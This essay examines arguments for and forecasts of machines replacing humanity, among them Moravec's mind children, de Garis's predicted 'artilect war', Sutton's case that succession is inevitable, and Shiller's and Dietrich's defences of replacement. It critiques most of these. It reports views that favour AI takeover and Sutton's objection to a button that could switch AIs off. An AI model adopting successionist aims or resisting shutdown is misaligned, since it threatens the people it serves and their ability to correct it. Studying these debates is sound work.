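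Moravec was also less certain than his boulder image suggests. He told Platt that his projection was "at least 50 percent probable". In *Mind Children* he borrowed Richard Dawkins's image of evolution as a blind watchmaker, and wrote that people can now guide the watchmaker's hand "if we choose". In 1998 he wrote that if people chose to stagnate, they would be "tragic failures" by his standards, which makes sense only if they could choose to stagnate. He said the grandest success possible for humanity would be to produce artificial offspring that far surpass us, so he would have wanted them even if he had thought people could prevent them.

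### Parents and children

Moravec told Platt that the robots would be "a continuation of us", and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents. Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) uses the same comparison to argue for setting our artificial descendants free.

The takeover in Moravec's story differs from parents leaving the world to their children, which most parents find bearable. Parents would die anyway, and their children rarely cause their deaths. The takeover ends the lives of people who could have gone on living, including a great many human children. It may also leave no people once the Exes have replaced humanity, whereas a human generation is followed by more people.

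Moravec accepted replacement by machines because he believed humanity would not last for ever in its present form. Sooner or later, he thought, a comet, an incurable disease or a change in the sun would destroy it, and only beings made differently would survive. This is a good reason to have machine descendants somewhere, but a poor reason to let them have the Earth as well, since by his own account they have limitless space in every direction.

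Charles Rubin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003), asked why the machines should see us as a parent when "prey" is a more likely label for a defeated competitor. He argued that human moral limits suit human nature, and that beings with a different nature have less reason to respect them. Moravec partly agreed, so he wanted people to build tame machines that would behave like dutiful children. But in his story the Exes, which nobody has made dutiful, settle humanity's fate.

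Moravec also argued that the machines would be our descendants because human thought would shape them, and that our thoughts represent us better than the chemistry of our cells. He compared this to music moving from vinyl to CDs, where the tune is what matters. The comparison works only if the machines keep the parts of us that we care about. A computer virus is also wholly a product of human thought, but people don't regard one as a descendant.

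### Inherited values

Moravec expected the first robots to start with "our values, skills and dreams". His 1993 essay explains how Exes might keep some of them. Each would often change its detailed design but rarely its "constitution" of basic principles. Exes that had been companies would probably retain much of the law that people had given them. Exes would also have a reason to behave decently, because minds that could remember how billions of others had behaved would avoid doing business with cheats.

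This is a reasonable argument for expecting Exes to be honest with one another. But a good reputation is useful for dealing with those who have something to trade, and a retired human would have almost nothing an Ex wanted. Moravec wrote that being eaten might be "routine" for humans who waited too long on Earth before becoming Exes.

The constitutions would also change occasionally, by accident or after long study, and the more effective versions would spread. Over time this would favour whatever values helped an Ex to prosper, whether or not people had ever held them. Penrose found it almost inconceivable that anyone could trust natural selection among computer programs, which has not been operating for billions of years as biological selection has.

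Rubin also argued that old parts of the human brain survive because evolution builds new parts on top of them, whereas a being that designs itself can throw away whatever it dislikes. He quoted Moravec conceding much of this. Moravec wrote that even people who moved their minds into machines would have to "die bit by bit" to keep up with their competitors, and that their present memories and interests would at best end up in an archive.

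### The promise of resurrection

Moravec also told Platt that robots are much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are, because they would be curious about their origins and re-creating us would use very little of their resources. In his 1992 essay *Pigs in Cyberspace*, he estimated that a human brain would require less than 10¹⁵ bits of storage, a person with a body and immediate surroundings about 10¹⁸, and a city of a million people 10²⁴. If every hundred atoms of the solar system stored one bit, there would be room for about 10³⁰ such cities.

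On these figures the machines would have enough storage, but they would also need the information to store. Moravec imagined that the expanding cyberspace would record whatever it consumed, so anyone alive at the time might continue as a simulation without noticing. To bring back the dead, the machines would have to trace physical events backwards from the present. Penrose called this a "total misconception", arguing that no increase in computing power would make it possible and that nobody could know the state of the world accurately enough.

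Penrose's objection does not apply to people the machines record while alive. They would still depend on the machines wanting to keep them, and Rubin pointed out that love and curiosity are human characteristics. It is also not obvious that someone survives if a machine destroys them and runs a copy. Moravec was not troubled by these doubts. He thought we are probably living in a simulation already, because the robots would re-create our world many times and the original exists at most once.

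### Would anyone be there?

Most of Penrose's review is about whether machines could have minds at all. He saw three possibilities:

- Thinking is computation, and anything that carries out the right computation is conscious. In that case, people would eventually have to face a future like Moravec's.
- A computer could imitate everything the brain does without being conscious, as John Searle held. Machines might then take over, and "insentient robots" would rule the planet.
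- The brain does something that no computer can. Computers would then never really understand anything, and people would stay in charge. Penrose believed something like this.

Penrose complained that Moravec took the first for granted and did not tell readers that it was controversial. He also attacked Moravec's best-known thought experiment, in which a robot surgeon replaces a patient's brain with a computer simulation, layer by layer. The patient has a button for comparing the simulation with the living tissue, and approves each step because nothing feels different. Penrose replied that as the patient's awareness faded, whatever remained of it might become less able to notice the loss, so the patient's approval would prove very little.

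Moravec said in 1998 that evolution had made the brain by trial and error, and that he knew of no credible hint that a powerful enough computer could not emulate it. He expected robots to develop models of people's feelings and apply them to themselves, so that they would say things like "I don't like to bump into things". He thought that if a robot seemed conscious and said it was, nobody could prove otherwise. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil*, attributed the disagreement with Searle to a clash between the intuitions of traditional philosophy and the new sciences of mind.

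Events have supported Moravec's view of what machines can do. Computers now produce original mathematics, which is strong evidence against Penrose's view that they would never achieve insight. It is not evidence against Searle's view, which allows that a machine could do everything a person does and feel nothing. If nobody can disprove that a robot is conscious, nobody can prove it either. People who made way for mind children on Moravec's assurance would risk leaving the Earth to machines that experience nothing.

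### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, thought *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, according to Platt. He explained the comparison to Pörksen in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, an interview published in German in 2000 and in English in 2023. He saw little point in arguing about whether engineers could build Moravec's machines, which he thought were far off if they were possible at all. He worried about how Moravec's ideas affect the way people see themselves now.

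Weizenbaum said the Nazis helped make mass murder seem legitimate by describing Jews as vermin. He feared that if people came to believe that a human being is *nothing more than* an information-processing machine, they would lose their reverence for human beings and find the end of humanity bearable. He did not object to scientists comparing a person to a machine to study some aspect of that person, as long as they did not mistake that aspect for the whole. He made clear that he was not calling Moravec a Nazi.

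The comparison is still unfair in one important respect, because Moravec wanted everybody to have a long and luxurious retirement, and even hoped that the machines would bring back the dead. But some of his remarks fit Weizenbaum's description. He asked Platt whether we really want "more millennia of the same old human soap opera", and he wrote of "Earth's small-minded biological natives" in a book he was then trying to publish. Readers who accept this view of humanity will find it easier to accept the takeover.

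Weizenbaum also suspected that men in AI envied women's ability to bear children. Platt had asked Moravec whether robots were a substitute for children of his own, and Moravec said no, because he had been obsessed with robots long before the question arose. A guess about Moravec's motives cannot show that his arguments are wrong.

Moravec could imagine no more exalted role for humanity than to produce robot descendants, and he meant this as a compliment. Weizenbaum thought that people are human because each lives an individual life at a particular time and in a particular society. A machine would have a different history, he thought, so it would never be a human being, however closely it resembled one. If he was right, the robots could carry all our knowledge without being a continuation of us.

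## Why did Hugo de Garis forecast a war over building godlike machines?

Moravec expected people to accept their replacement quietly as long as they kept receiving pensions. Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born computer scientist who worked on artificial brains in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China, thought many of them would kill rather than accept it. He forecast a world war late in this century between people who want to build godlike machines and people determined to stop them, and he expected billions of deaths. He called such a machine an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". He wanted people to build artilects even though he thought they might exterminate humanity.

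### From a moral dilemma to billions of dead

De Garis's early writing is much less grim than his later work. In an article for AI Magazine, *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989), he predicted that global politics in the twenty-first century would center on whether people or artilects should be the dominant species, and he called for a world conference. In a companion paper he wrote that year, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), he named the two sides and expected a bitter conflict between them on "a planetary and military scale". He gave no death toll, and he still saw ways to avoid the conflict. A world government might enforce a ban, or at least a moratorium, or the enthusiasts could move to a distant planet and build their machines there, though he conceded that the machines might come back.

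In 1997 de Garis told Wired that the enthusiasts would escape from the Earth. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, noticed that this closely resembled Moravec's future, in which the most advanced machines also live in space. By 1999 de Garis was forecasting a far deadlier war. A mailing-list post from that year, *Artilects & stuff*, quotes him as believing that a war killing billions would be "almost inevitable" before 2100.

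In a February 2001 essay, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001), de Garis wrote that he could see no way to avoid such a war. He set out the whole scenario in a book manuscript, *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), and used the same title for a book in 2005 and a short conference paper in 2008 (de Garis, 2008). His confidence varied between texts. In the manuscript he calls his ideas about how the war might start "obviously tentative", but in the abstract of the 2008 paper he states flatly that the war will kill billions.

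### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

In de Garis's scheme, Cosmists want humanity to build artilects, Terrans oppose it, and Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains. He named the Cosmists after the cosmos and the Terrans after *terra*, the Latin for earth, and admitted in the manuscript that he had picked these two names to favour the Cosmists.

Cosmists argue from the size of the universe. People live for about eighty years on one planet among a trillion trillion stars, and Cosmists find human concerns petty at that scale. Artilects could explore the whole universe. De Garis also thought Cosmism would give scientists a religion they could believe in, with gods they could build.

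The religion scholar Robert Geraci found the same mixture in popular books on robotics and AI. His *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) traced three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief in them: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. De Garis fits the first two well, but the third suits only his Cyborgs, since an ordinary Cosmist may have no place in the new world. De Garis himself called Cosmism a religion. The resemblance does not make his forecast false, but it is a good reason to check whether he had evidence that nobody could stop the artilects or was only strongly drawn to the idea of them.

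De Garis explained why he was a Cosmist with a story about an alien who visits the Earth three billion years ago and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything larger. Plants, animals and Beethoven's Ninth would never exist. He thought that refusing to build artilects would be a similar loss. The rise of larger creatures was "no picnic for the bacteria", he wrote, but bacteria are still here in enormous numbers. The story therefore doesn't justify risking the extinction of the older form of life, as Cosmists are willing to do.

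He also wrote that a Cosmist would count one artilect as worth a trillion trillion human beings. In the 2001 essay, speaking for himself, he gave a similar figure of a trillion trillion trillion. These numbers closely resemble his estimates of how much faster artilects would compute. He offered no other basis for them, and people don't usually think that calculating twice as fast makes someone worth twice as much.

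Terrans are mainly afraid, and their best argument is that nobody could predict what an artilect would do. De Garis thought that a brain was too complicated for engineers to design, so they would have to evolve one by making random changes, testing the results and keeping the best. He built his own machines this way, including one that evolved small networks of artificial neurons, which he hoped to combine into the brain of a robot kitten. He usually didn't try to find out how the networks worked. Engineers now train AI systems mostly by adjusting a network's connections little by little, but they can't fully explain the result either.

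If an artilect's behavior is unpredictable, nobody can promise that it will not treat people as people treat mosquitoes. Vinge doubted that long-term planning was practical because he saw an opaque wall across the future. De Garis's Terrans also think artilects are unpredictable, and they conclude that humanity must not build them. They insist on zero risk, which no test or safeguard could guarantee, so the two sides have nothing to negotiate about.

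De Garis thought that becoming Cyborgs would let people avoid the war only if all of humanity turned into artilects at the same speed, so that nobody was left to fight. He imagined a mother adding a computer the size of a grain of sugar to her baby's brain. The grain would have trillions of times the brain's capacity, so almost none of the child's thinking would still be human, and a Terran would say that she had killed her baby. Terrans would also be unable to tell Cyborgs from people at a distance, which would frighten them more and bring the war closer. Vinge, by contrast, had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be the safer approach.

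### The arithmetic of a godlike machine

De Garis got his estimate for the brain by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 10,000 connections each, and by a maximum of 10 signals a second through each connection. For artilects, he assumed that engineers would learn to store one bit on every atom and switch it in a femtosecond, a thousandth of a trillionth of a second.

| | Parts | Changes per second, each | Total bits per second | Multiple of a brain |
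|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Handheld artilect | 10²⁴ atoms | 10¹⁵ | about 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁴ |
| Asteroid-sized artilect | about 10³⁷ atoms | 10¹⁵ | 10⁵² | 10³⁶ |

De Garis rounded up the handheld total, which should be 10³⁹. In 2008 he did not state how many atoms the asteroid contained, so the number in the table is calculated from his total. His 2001 manuscript had put an artilect the size of an asteroid or larger at 10⁵⁵ or even 10⁶⁵, up to ten trillion times higher than the 2008 total. He expected engineers to reach one bit per atom by about 2020, but memory chips still used many thousands of atoms per bit.

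Even if the hardware were possible, these ratios would measure its switching speed, not its intelligence. De Garis partly accepted this. He wrote in 2001 that speed and size are only prerequisites for intelligence, and in 2008 that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's 10¹⁶ but nowhere near as intelligent as a person. He expected brain science to supply what was missing, but described artilects as having *mental* capacities trillions of trillions of times above ours.

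Chess shows that a huge gain in computing speed can produce a much smaller gain in ability. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so a program that checks every possible line has 35 times as much work to do for each extra turn it looks ahead. A program running 10²⁴ times faster could look only fifteen turns further ahead. It would play much better, but not 10²⁴ times better, and it could still only play chess. A better-designed program might gain far more from the same hardware, but that gain would depend on the program's design, which the arithmetic leaves out.

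De Garis's argument doesn't depend on such enormous numbers. A machine only somewhat better than people at strategy and persuasion could be dangerous, and people might well fight over whether to build it.

### The route to war

De Garis expected the conflict to begin with household robots. People would buy them to clean, teach their children and provide company, and would replace them every few years with cleverer ones. Eventually millions of owners would notice the robots getting closer to human intelligence and ask how clever they were going to get. By then, much of the world's economy would depend on the robot industry. Defence ministries would be even less willing to stop development, because neither the United States nor China could let the other build better robot soldiers.

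De Garis told Bruno Bayley in a Vice interview that people would become alarmed before the machines were really smart, and so would fight each other. He rejected the "Terminator scenario" of humans fighting machines. He expected political parties to form around the question of building them, and then somebody to start assassinating the heads of robot companies and setting fire to their factories.

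In the 2008 version, the Terrans know they must act before artilects exist, because artilects will win any fight. So the Terrans take over a world government and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs. But the Cosmists have been reading Terran arguments for years and have weapons ready. Each side's preparations give the other a reason to attack sooner.

The 2001 manuscript describes a longer path to war. Some disaster, perhaps a household robot poisoning its owners' drinks, turns the public against the machines, and the United Nations tries to ban any further increase in their intelligence. Countries that depend on robots resist the ban for a while. A few hundred Cosmists escape to an asteroid, posing as a mining company or a religious order, and work on artilects and on weapons such as plagues of microscopic robots. The Terrans find them, each side threatens the other, and war breaks out. If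 the Terrans win, a new generation of Cosmists tries again some decades later, "until eventually the Cosmists win".

The longer version undermines de Garis's argument about momentum. He wrote that economic and military pressure would make artilects almost impossible to stop, but he also thought that every country would probably adopt Terran policies in the end. If so, governments can overcome the pressure, at least officially. In his story, a small group of fanatics defeats the ban because they can build an artilect in secret. Whether they could do this depends on how much equipment the work needs and how easily others can detect it, and he could only guess at both.

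His forecast also depends on there being decades for the parties, the ban and the secret colony. He expected that much time because he thought brain science would advance one piece at a time, but he admitted he might be wrong. If machines suddenly improved themselves, he wrote, they could escape human control in seconds and the whole debate would become irrelevant. If the shortest current forecasts for superhuman AI are right, there would be no time for most of the steps he described.

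The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubted the forecast for a different reason. In his profile *Hugo de Garis*, he wrote that another world war, if one came, would probably be about religion, money and national pride. But he expected the quarrel over AI to become a huge part of public life, mixed up with these older conflicts. This seems more plausible than a war between two pure ideologies, because in de Garis's account the rivalry between the United States and China drives the military race, and that rivalry would exist without any Cosmists.

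### What the death tolls can show

De Garis predicted that the war would cause "gigadeath", his word for billions of deaths. He reached this estimate by plotting the deaths from earlier wars, about 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second, and extending the line to the late twenty-first century.

If the Second World War killed 75 million people, war deaths rose 75-fold in about 133 years. If they kept rising at that rate, a war in 2080 would kill about 7 billion people. But the estimate depends heavily on which wars are compared. The rate of increase between the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War gives about 2 billion deaths in 2080, while the rate between the two world wars gives more than 80 billion, roughly ten times the number of people alive now.

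De Garis drew his line through only three points, used only some of the largest wars, and left out everything after 1945. No war since then has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War, so a more recent point would have bent the line downwards. His figures were also inconsistent. He put the number of people killed for political reasons in the twentieth century at about 200 million in the 2001 essay and about 300 million in 2008.

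The graph does support the modest conclusion that an all-out war between great powers with late twenty-first-century weapons could kill billions. Nuclear weapons had already made that possible. But the graph doesn't show how likely such a war is, or whether people would fight it over artilects.

### The audience votes

De Garis had some evidence that people would divide over the question. At the end of his talks, he asked the audience whether humanity should build artilects, even though the most advanced ones might choose to exterminate people. He had expected about 10 percent to say yes, but usually 40 to 60 percent did.

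Many people said yes even after hearing about the risk, but they had chosen to attend a lecture on artificial brains and voted right after listening to a man who found artilects magnificent. They also risked nothing by raising a hand. De Garis did not treat the votes as a forecast of the final sides, because he thought most people would become Terrans once they were frightened.

De Garis believed that such an even split would make the war more bitter. But he also noticed that most of his listeners were, like him, "highly ambivalent". Ambivalent people can split a vote as evenly as two groups of fanatics, but they are much less likely to fight over it.

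### "Because we will choose to do it"

In 2008 de Garis wrote that building artilects "will be inevitable, because we will choose to do it". He thought curiosity was in our genes, and that not building them would go against human nature.

This is a prediction about a choice. Suppose a child can have either chocolate cake or boiled cabbage. Her parents may be quite certain that she will choose the cake, but what she eats still depends on her choice. In the same way, de Garis could be right that people will choose to build artilects, but there would still be none if they chose otherwise. So a forecast of what people will want cannot establish the inevitability claim.

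It is also unclear who "we" are. About half the people in de Garis's audiences chose not to build artilects, and he expected most of humanity to agree with them eventually. He compared the urge to build artilects to Edmund Hillary's urge to climb Everest, which suggests a better argument. Most people have never wanted to climb Everest, but a few did, and that was enough. If a few hundred determined people could build an artilect, everyone else's choice would not matter much unless they could stop the builders.

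The Terrans start a war because they think they can stop the artilects. If artilects were certain to arrive whatever the Terrans did, a first strike would achieve nothing but deaths. People sometimes fight hopeless wars, so de Garis could say that the Terrans are mistaken. He could also say they are fighting for time, since in his story each Terran victory delays the artilects by a few decades, which would matter a great deal to the people alive then. Either way, he couldn't use the Terrans' determination as evidence that the machines are unstoppable.

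De Garis's wording varied on how inevitable this future was. In the 2001 essay, he wrote that machines would probably surpass people this century "if humanity chooses to allow it to happen", but later that the rise of the artilect "will probably be inevitable". He ends the manuscript's war scenario with "a kind of cosmic inevitability", then immediately adds the weaker remark that humanity "may not be able to stop it".

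De Garis seems to have been more fatalistic about the war than about the machines. He considered eight ways in which humanity might avoid a catastrophe and thought none of them very probable. For example, everyone might become a Cyborg, or unknown alien machines might destroy the artilects. He thought only one might actually happen, in which the Cosmists would build their artilects in deep space and the artilects would then leave the solar system. He left out the moratorium and the enforceable ban that he had discussed in 1990, although a negotiated limit seems at least as plausible as a rescue by aliens. He invited readers to send him a better idea so that he could sleep at night.

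### The brain builder who raised the alarm

De Garis wrote in the manuscript that he was publicly a Terran and privately a Cosmist. For about ten years he had presented both sides without choosing, until friends accused him of hypocrisy. He then chose the Cosmists, but he never felt fully Cosmist. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he wrote that he knew something of what genocide means. He wanted people to remember him as the father of the artificial brain and dreaded becoming "the father of gigadeath".

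De Garis had conflicting views. In the essay he wrote that never seeing the birth of the artilects would be a greater tragedy than the end of the human species, and he admitted that this sounded monstrous. In the manuscript he asked himself whether he would carry on if he were certain that billions of people would die as a result. As a Cosmist he answered yes, but he also found the idea "totally repulsive", and he left the question open.

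De Garis built artificial brains while warning that building them might destroy the world. A person can consistently do both, as many engineers do, though Goertzel called him a "seething, bubbling mass of contradictions" for it. De Garis argued that useful artificial brains would come decades before dangerous ones, so work should continue for the next thirty or forty years while humanity debated whether to stop before the machines became too clever.

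This plan conflicts with de Garis's own prediction that artificial brains would support the world economy and arm its most powerful states. If he was right, a ban will be much harder in thirty years than before the industry exists, so somebody who wanted humanity to have a real choice would want it to choose early. De Garis answered that only a police state able to search the homes of suspected Cosmists could stop the research. That may be true, but if his own work made no difference to whether artilects arrived, he had little reason to feel the "terrible burden of responsibility" he described.

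De Garis saw no way to prevent the war. He took comfort in expecting to die peacefully in bed before it began, but he feared for his grandchildren. He still gave talks and interviews, tried to persuade the ethicist Peter Singer to write a book on the subject, and planned a Hollywood film to frighten the public into paying attention.

His later statements vary in strength. De Garis and Halioris (2009) wrote only that the debate "has the potential to cause conflict on a global scale", and urged research and discussion to prepare for it. In *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012), an interview given after he had retired, he again forecast a war that could kill billions in the second half of the century. *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*, the Lifeboat Foundation's summary of a more recent interview, describes him as impressed by current AI systems, which he treats almost as intellectual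 companions. He doubts that people can guarantee lasting control over self-improving machines and is still torn about whether to build them.

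## Who accepts replacement by machines today, and on what grounds?

De Garis remained torn about whether to build artilects, but Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, seems to be at peace with the machines he expects to succeed us. Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He believes that succession is inevitable and that people should be proud of it. Others who accept replacement hold only one of these beliefs.

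### Sutton's four steps

In September 2025 Sutton explained his view in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Patel. He thinks that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable", for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
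3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around are bound to gain resources and power.

Sutton called the result "sort of inevitable" and said that all four steps seemed sure to happen, though he gave no date. His conclusion is milder than it first sounds because it allows for augmented humans. The most powerful beings on Earth might still be people, with computers in their brains.

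The first step is true, but people can stop one thing without agreeing on how to run the world. The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 had little in common, and they still agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from a research institute that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, treats an "off switch" for AI development as something humanity could build, though whether rival states would build it is a harder question.

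Sutton's second step, that people will work out how intelligence works, is stronger than his argument needs. Engineers have already built systems that do original mathematics without fully understanding how those systems do it, so superintelligence might arrive before anyone understands intelligence. His third step, that we won't stop at the human level, depends on the first. Engineers have no special reason to stop there, but this step, like de Garis's forecast, predicts a choice that other people might prevent.

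The fourth step is much more plausible if we compare species. Chimpanzees are stronger than we are, but their survival depends on us. Comparisons between people make the step look doubtful, since the physicists who designed the atomic bomb did not get to decide where to drop it, and the cleverest people in a country rarely govern it. But a superintelligence would presumably differ from us more than a physicist differs from a general, so the comparison between species is probably the better guide.

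Power also depends on what an intelligent agent is trying to do. Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A machine that was very good at achieving goals would also be very good at getting resources when its goals required them. But if its goal was to do what its owners asked, it would get those resources for them, which might be terrible for everybody else but would not be succession to AI.

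Power also doesn't have to pass from people to machines all at once. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set goals one could plausibly reach and to reach them reliably. They point out that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another, and that one group can have control when another has lost it. For example, people might no longer decide how factories run but still decide how to share what the factories make.

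Sutton's argument is decent but conditional. If nobody can stop superintelligence and its makers fail to give it goals that serve people, it will very probably displace humanity.

### What Sutton thinks people can still influence

Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly and that people should try to make the future good. He thinks people can choose to treat the machines as offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or to be horrified. He finds it curious that such a strong feeling could be a choice.

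Sutton also advised people to concentrate on their families and local goals, which they can control much better than the universe. He thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, because people with different plans would then fight over them. When Patel suggested giving AIs good values, as parents do with children, Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone agrees on. But he was content with teaching general principles, and he added that change should be voluntary.

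Sutton is therefore a fatalist about succession, but only partly resigned to how it happens. Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument and still wanted to steer AI so that the change would benefit humans. Sutton said he was open to change because he thinks the current situation is "pretty bad". Patel answered that a Russian in the 1900s who was tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer.

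Sutton also remarked that most people have little influence now, since they do not decide who controls the atom bombs. Some writers go further and argue that humanity cannot lose control it never had. This argument overlooks the levels that Chin and colleagues describe. A farmer with no say over nuclear weapons can still decide what to plant and whether to have children, and she could lose both choices.

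Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes an October 2025 Wall Street Journal report in which Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn a child off for doing wrong. Parents wouldn't, but no toddler could end the human race, and societies do lock up adults who are dangerous enough. When the reporter asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton moved from prediction to a judgment about value, replying that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

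### Bound to happen, or good?

Whether something is inevitable is a separate question from whether it is good. Everyone who lives long enough becomes frail, and hardly anybody is pleased about it. It might be wonderful if everyone on Earth shared a second language, but Esperanto has been available since 1887 and most people have never learned any of it.

People may hold both beliefs about replacement, only one, or neither. Sutton holds both, as Moravec did before him. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting a man who builds AI at one of the big companies and thinks nobody can now stop superintelligence. He expects a benevolent machine to rule us. He told her casually that he would prefer a different outcome but feared extinction more.

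The philosophers Derek Shiller and Eric Dietrich think that replacement would be good and try to persuade people to choose it, which they would hardly need to do if it were inevitable. A treaty that reliably stopped superintelligence would refute Sutton's four steps, but Shiller could still say that the treaty was a mistake. The philosopher Émile Torres rejects both the view that replacement would be good and the view that it is inevitable. Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, calls for boycotts, protests and regulation while there is still time to stop the AI companies.

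### The argument that machines would be better

Most people who worry about a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI) want to prevent it. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts their proposals into actions by society, external constraints on what machines can do, and internal designs that make machines safe. Successionists do not see humanity's replacement as a catastrophe, so they have little use for constraints meant to keep people in control. But they ought to care a great deal about internal design, because they believe a successor is worth having only if it is the right kind.

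Their argument about value goes roughly like this:

1. Moral worth depends on such things as consciousness, happiness, love and insight, and not on being made of living cells.
2. People will be able to build machines that have more of these things than people do.
3. The land, energy and effort that sustain human lives could sustain better machine lives instead.
4. People should greatly improve the lives of future generations when the cost to themselves is comparatively small, even if this changes who those generations are.
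5. So people should let machines replace them.

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* gives the most careful version of the argument. He assumes the second premise and mostly defends the fourth, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He supports it with an easier case. Suppose we burn all the coal we like and ruin the climate. Our choices also affect who meets whom and has children, so the people living in that climate would not otherwise have existed. If their lives are still worth living, we have not made any of them worse off, but most people think we would still be doing wrong.

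Shiller infers that what matters is how well off future people are, whoever they are. If we shouldn't make the future much worse for a small gain to ourselves, he sees no good reason to deny that we should accept a small loss to make it much better. He adds that nearly every big policy both helps and harms later generations, so if only the harm counted, we could justify hardly any of them.

Shiller's argument needs benefits to future people to count as much as harms do, but his last point shows only that they count for something. Someone could think it very wrong to leave behind a miserable world, but only slightly regrettable to leave a decent one when a splendid one was possible. Shiller calls making way "the good and decent thing" to do, but he does not say that people have an obligation to do it.

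He does not want anyone to force replacement on people alive now or to commit suicide. Humanity would die out gradually as each generation had fewer children, with machines to keep the last people company. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and eight billion people would dwindle to one in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

Shiller's plan might not lead to human extinction, because he rules out stopping anyone from having natural children. If one person in a hundred belonged to a community that went on having large families, humanity would not die out. He could probably accept that outcome, since he says elsewhere that a token number of humans in small communities would be compatible with the spirit of his proposal.

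Shiller considers the objection that imperfection gives life its depth. He replies that designers could give machines whatever imperfections were good for them, even gambling problems, and that humans are unlikely to have ended up with the ideal amount of misery by chance. Others would rather improve people than replace them, but Shiller expects it to be easier to build a good life from scratch than to repair a body that was never meant to be easy to fix. He adds that even perfect people would need a great deal of farmland. The farmland argument is the stronger of the two because it would still apply if medicine cured everything.

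### Dietrich's better robots

Shiller says in a footnote that it is about as plausible that people should also eradicate all animal life on Earth, which would end the suffering of wild animals and free more resources for machines. Dietrich, by contrast, wants humans to go partly for the animals' sake, so people who agree that machines should replace humanity can still disagree about what should happen to other animals.

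In *After the Humans are Gone*, Dietrich compares humanity to an asteroid, because many biologists think we are causing a mass extinction. He also thinks that people are too cruel to one another and that education will never cure them. He first published that part of the argument in 2001, and *Homo sapiens 2.0* gives it at more length. He argues that people become moral through what he calls the Copernican turn, the realisation that they are not the centre of the universe and that other beings matter as they do. In his view, evolution stops them from getting very far, because it gave them strong preferences for their relatives, their own group and mating. As evidence, he cites the finding that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child will suffer abuse.

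Machines would have no such past, so Dietrich thinks they would complete the turn instantly and know that slavery is wrong as soon as they considered it. He writes that people could then "exit, stage left", having preserved the best of themselves in a better form.

His own example counts against him. Whole societies thought slavery was decent 150 years ago, and now every country forbids it, although many people still practise it. Human genes have barely changed in that time. People may be born with a capacity for cruelty, but how much they show depends on more than their genes.

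Dietrich also makes building the machines sound too easy. He argues that since people are intelligent machines and are conscious, any machine with human-level intelligence will almost certainly be conscious too, so engineers will get consciousness "for free". But a machine can match an animal's ability without sharing its other traits. Every animal that can take off under its own power flaps its wings, and airliners don't. He then says that sympathy comes from the Copernican turn itself, but understanding what people hope for and fear doesn't guarantee sympathy for them. A good fraudster understands this about his victims and uses it to rob them.

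Dietrich considers an objection to his own plan. The machines would inherit a finished scientific view of the world without the awe and mystery that people started from, so they might feel no wonder and make no art or new science. They would spend their time "being good and being good stewards", which hardly seems a good enough reason for humans to die out. He answers that philosophy would give them something to wonder about, because they would find free will, consciousness and the nature of morality just as baffling as Aristotle did. His answer shows that he thinks a successor would need much more than good behaviour.

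### A party for the worthy successor

In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in New York about building a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace us. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in the Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

Faggella told his audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compared it to the flame of a torch that humanity carries. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry it much further if it could, and if AI could have kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine. He thought it would be silly to tie all our moral hopes to 23 chromosomes forever. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, he also told The Wall Street Journal that the eternal home of all moral value would not be "opposable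 thumbs".

Faggella therefore favours a machine takeover only if the successor is worthy. Shapiro (2026), who no longer believes in replacement, concedes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that there is no engineering reason why people must always be superior to machines. But being more capable is different from being more valuable, which is why anyone would rescue a toddler from a fire before a calculator, even though the calculator is far better at arithmetic.

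A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel over drinks that it would be okay if no humans survived. He said AIs have learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on in them. Another guest, a biologist, hoped that people would merge with AI, although he thought only a select group would make it through.

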